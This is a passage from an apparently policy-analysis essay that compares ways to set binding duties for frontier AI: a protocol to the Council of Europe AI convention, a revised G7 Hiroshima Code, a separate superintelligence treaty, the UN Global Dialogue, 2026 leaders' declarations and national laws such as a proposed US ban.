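However, only countries that have joined the biomedicine convention can join its cloning protocol. Germany and the UK never signed the convention, so neither could join the protocol, although both ban reproductive cloning in their own law. German critics thought the convention gave too little protection to people who cannot consent to research, while the British government found its limits on embryo research too strict. Disagreement over the AI convention's rules on companies could likewise keep a government out of a frontier protocol, even if it had no objection to testing models for weapons risks.

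### A revised Hiroshima Code

The G7 could change its Code faster than states could negotiate a protocol to the Council of Europe convention. The G7 governments would need to agree, but no parliament would have to ratify the changes. The governments could add a threshold above which developers should not release a model, a list of events that call for new tests, and a deadline for reporting incidents. These additions would build on the Code's existing text on dangerous capabilities.

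A revised Code would still not bind states, and it would bind companies only if governments copied it into law or buyers wrote it into contracts. It would also leave out China, which is not a G7 member. The timing is awkward because the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). The administration might object less to a voluntary text that American companies already claim to follow than to a treaty, but the presidency gives it considerable influence over whether the G7 discusses the subject.

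### A separate treaty

States that negotiated a new treaty could choose its members, voting rules and subject matter. They could invite China and cover training and military systems, and they would not have to present every duty as a matter of human rights. According to the commentary on Article 22, the Convention leaves room for future binding instruments that give more protection.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most detailed proposal and contains annotated draft treaty language. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The drafters expect that, in practice, the mechanisms they describe would be split among several agreements. They would leave details such as inspection arrangements to later talks, just as each country under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation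 Treaty settled its safeguards with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Finke examines when states should relax such limits, assuming that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used in training. The paper recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. Members could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances. States might be reluctant to join if there were no agreed way to raise the cap, since they would be giving up possible benefits for an unknown length of time. Finke also assumes that members could not switch off one another's AI infrastructure, so states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That is a weak safeguard if a government believes that a few months' lead will decide who dominates the economy.

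The negotiators would also have to decide when the treaty takes effect. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications, but these had to represent at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by states with a given share of the world's advanced computing power. Too strict a requirement could keep the treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because it requires ratification by all 44 countries on a list, and some have refused. But a looser requirement could let an AI treaty take effect without the United States or China, the two leading AI powers.

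The table compares the five routes.

| Route | Who has to agree | Whom it could bind |
|---|---|---|
| Conference recommendation | The Parties, by a majority not yet fixed | Nobody, though Parties should consider it in good faith |
| Amendment | The Committee of Ministers and then every Party | All Parties |
| Additional protocol | Two-thirds of votes in the Committee of Ministers, then the states that ratify | Only the states that ratify, normally from among the Parties |
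| Revised Hiroshima Code | The G7 governments | Nobody |
| Separate treaty | The states that negotiate it, under rules they choose | Any state that ratifies, possibly including China and the United States |

### The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The United Nations is the obvious place to bring in China and the many countries outside the Convention. Its General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution 79/325 for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to the United Nations (2026). El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries.

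The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of emerging agreement from the chairs' summary: countries must weigh AI's promise against its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits; governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the AI lifecycle; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. These areas include the lifecycle approach but no frontier safety duty or plan for a treaty. This is unsurprising because the Dialogue's mandate is to discuss rather than negotiate, and many delegations cared more about access to AI than about limits on the most capable models.

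The Dialogue could still help governments prepare for frontier safety duties. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed using it to build a step-by-step global roadmap. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments a common account of the evidence, and in September 2026 it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The next session of the Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

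At the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should use the Dialogue and the panel to agree on common baselines for frontier systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

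Guterres did not say whether the framework should be a treaty, and he will not be in office to pursue it. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore regard the choice of the next secretary-general as critical. They want the successor to continue the work of the panel and the Dialogue, which they see as part of a human rights approach that began with texts such as the UNESCO Recommendation.

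Rivalry between the US and China, the two leading AI powers, could defeat a UN framework more easily than a change of secretary-general could. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart. In July 2025 China proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, which suggests that it is willing to join international AI institutions, at least those it has helped design.

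### Who would build on existing texts

Most governments that have taken a public position want to build on existing mechanisms. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the president of Finland published. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China, the UK, France or Japan. They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

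In effect, the leaders asked for both routes at once and left the new institution as a possibility for later. This wording may have helped them agree, since governments wary of a treaty and governments that want an inspectorate could both sign it.

France joined a second initiative on 9 November, when six governments, ten companies and four civil society figures or groups signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which Canada's prime minister published. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta or xAI. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would partly fix the main weakness of the G7 Code's reports. They committed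 to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, throughout a model's lifecycle.

The Paris signatories credited the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments with laying the groundwork. They did not mention the Convention there, and neither did the 22 leaders in September. Norway and Canada joined both initiatives and have signed the Convention, so the omission is unlikely to be an oversight. A treaty that is not in force and was written mainly to address discrimination and public services may not have seemed an obvious place for frontier duties. Its supporters will have a chance to change this at the next international AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. Switzerland has signed the Convention, and a conference in Zurich in September discussed its path to ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

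Many campaigners also argue from existing law. Global Partners Digital (2026) argues that international human rights law already requires states to restrict practices that are not necessary, proportionate and lawful, and that red lines simply apply this logic to AI. Its examples are biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative systems. These are all uses of AI, so they fit Article 16(4) of the Convention much better than a limit on dangerous capabilities would.

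The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable international limits that would "build upon and enforce" existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. As of December 2026, governments have issued declarations but have not reached an agreement that provides for any enforcement.

### Who wants a new treaty or national law

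Supporters of a new treaty generally fear the creation of superintelligence more than the misuse of a released product. They think duties that begin with release come too late, and that letting each government choose its own measures would leave the least careful country free to keep developing it. Their case is strongest here, since none of the three lifecycle texts limits training. Feasibility is the main weakness, because the 2025 draft assumes that major governments have already recognised the danger and offers little to a government that has not.

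Others want countries to act without waiting for each other. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for coordination at the UN in September 2026 but asked every country to act immediately through its own law. The institute wants governments to license AI systems before development and before release, make companies and their executives liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous work, and bar firms that don't comply from their markets. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) similarly urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning.

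In the United States, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill is not law. Sanders presented it on the same day that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards.

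National law has a clear advantage over all five international routes because a single legislature can adopt it and a regulator can enforce it against a named company. An American law would also reach most of the leading developers. The standard objection is that a country that restricts its own developers helps foreign competitors. A country could partly answer this by excluding foreign models that fail the same tests from its home market, but foreign competitors would keep any advantage in other markets and in military use. Governments that take the objection seriously therefore have a reason to pursue a treaty as well, and a state that already has such a law would find a treaty much easier to ratify.
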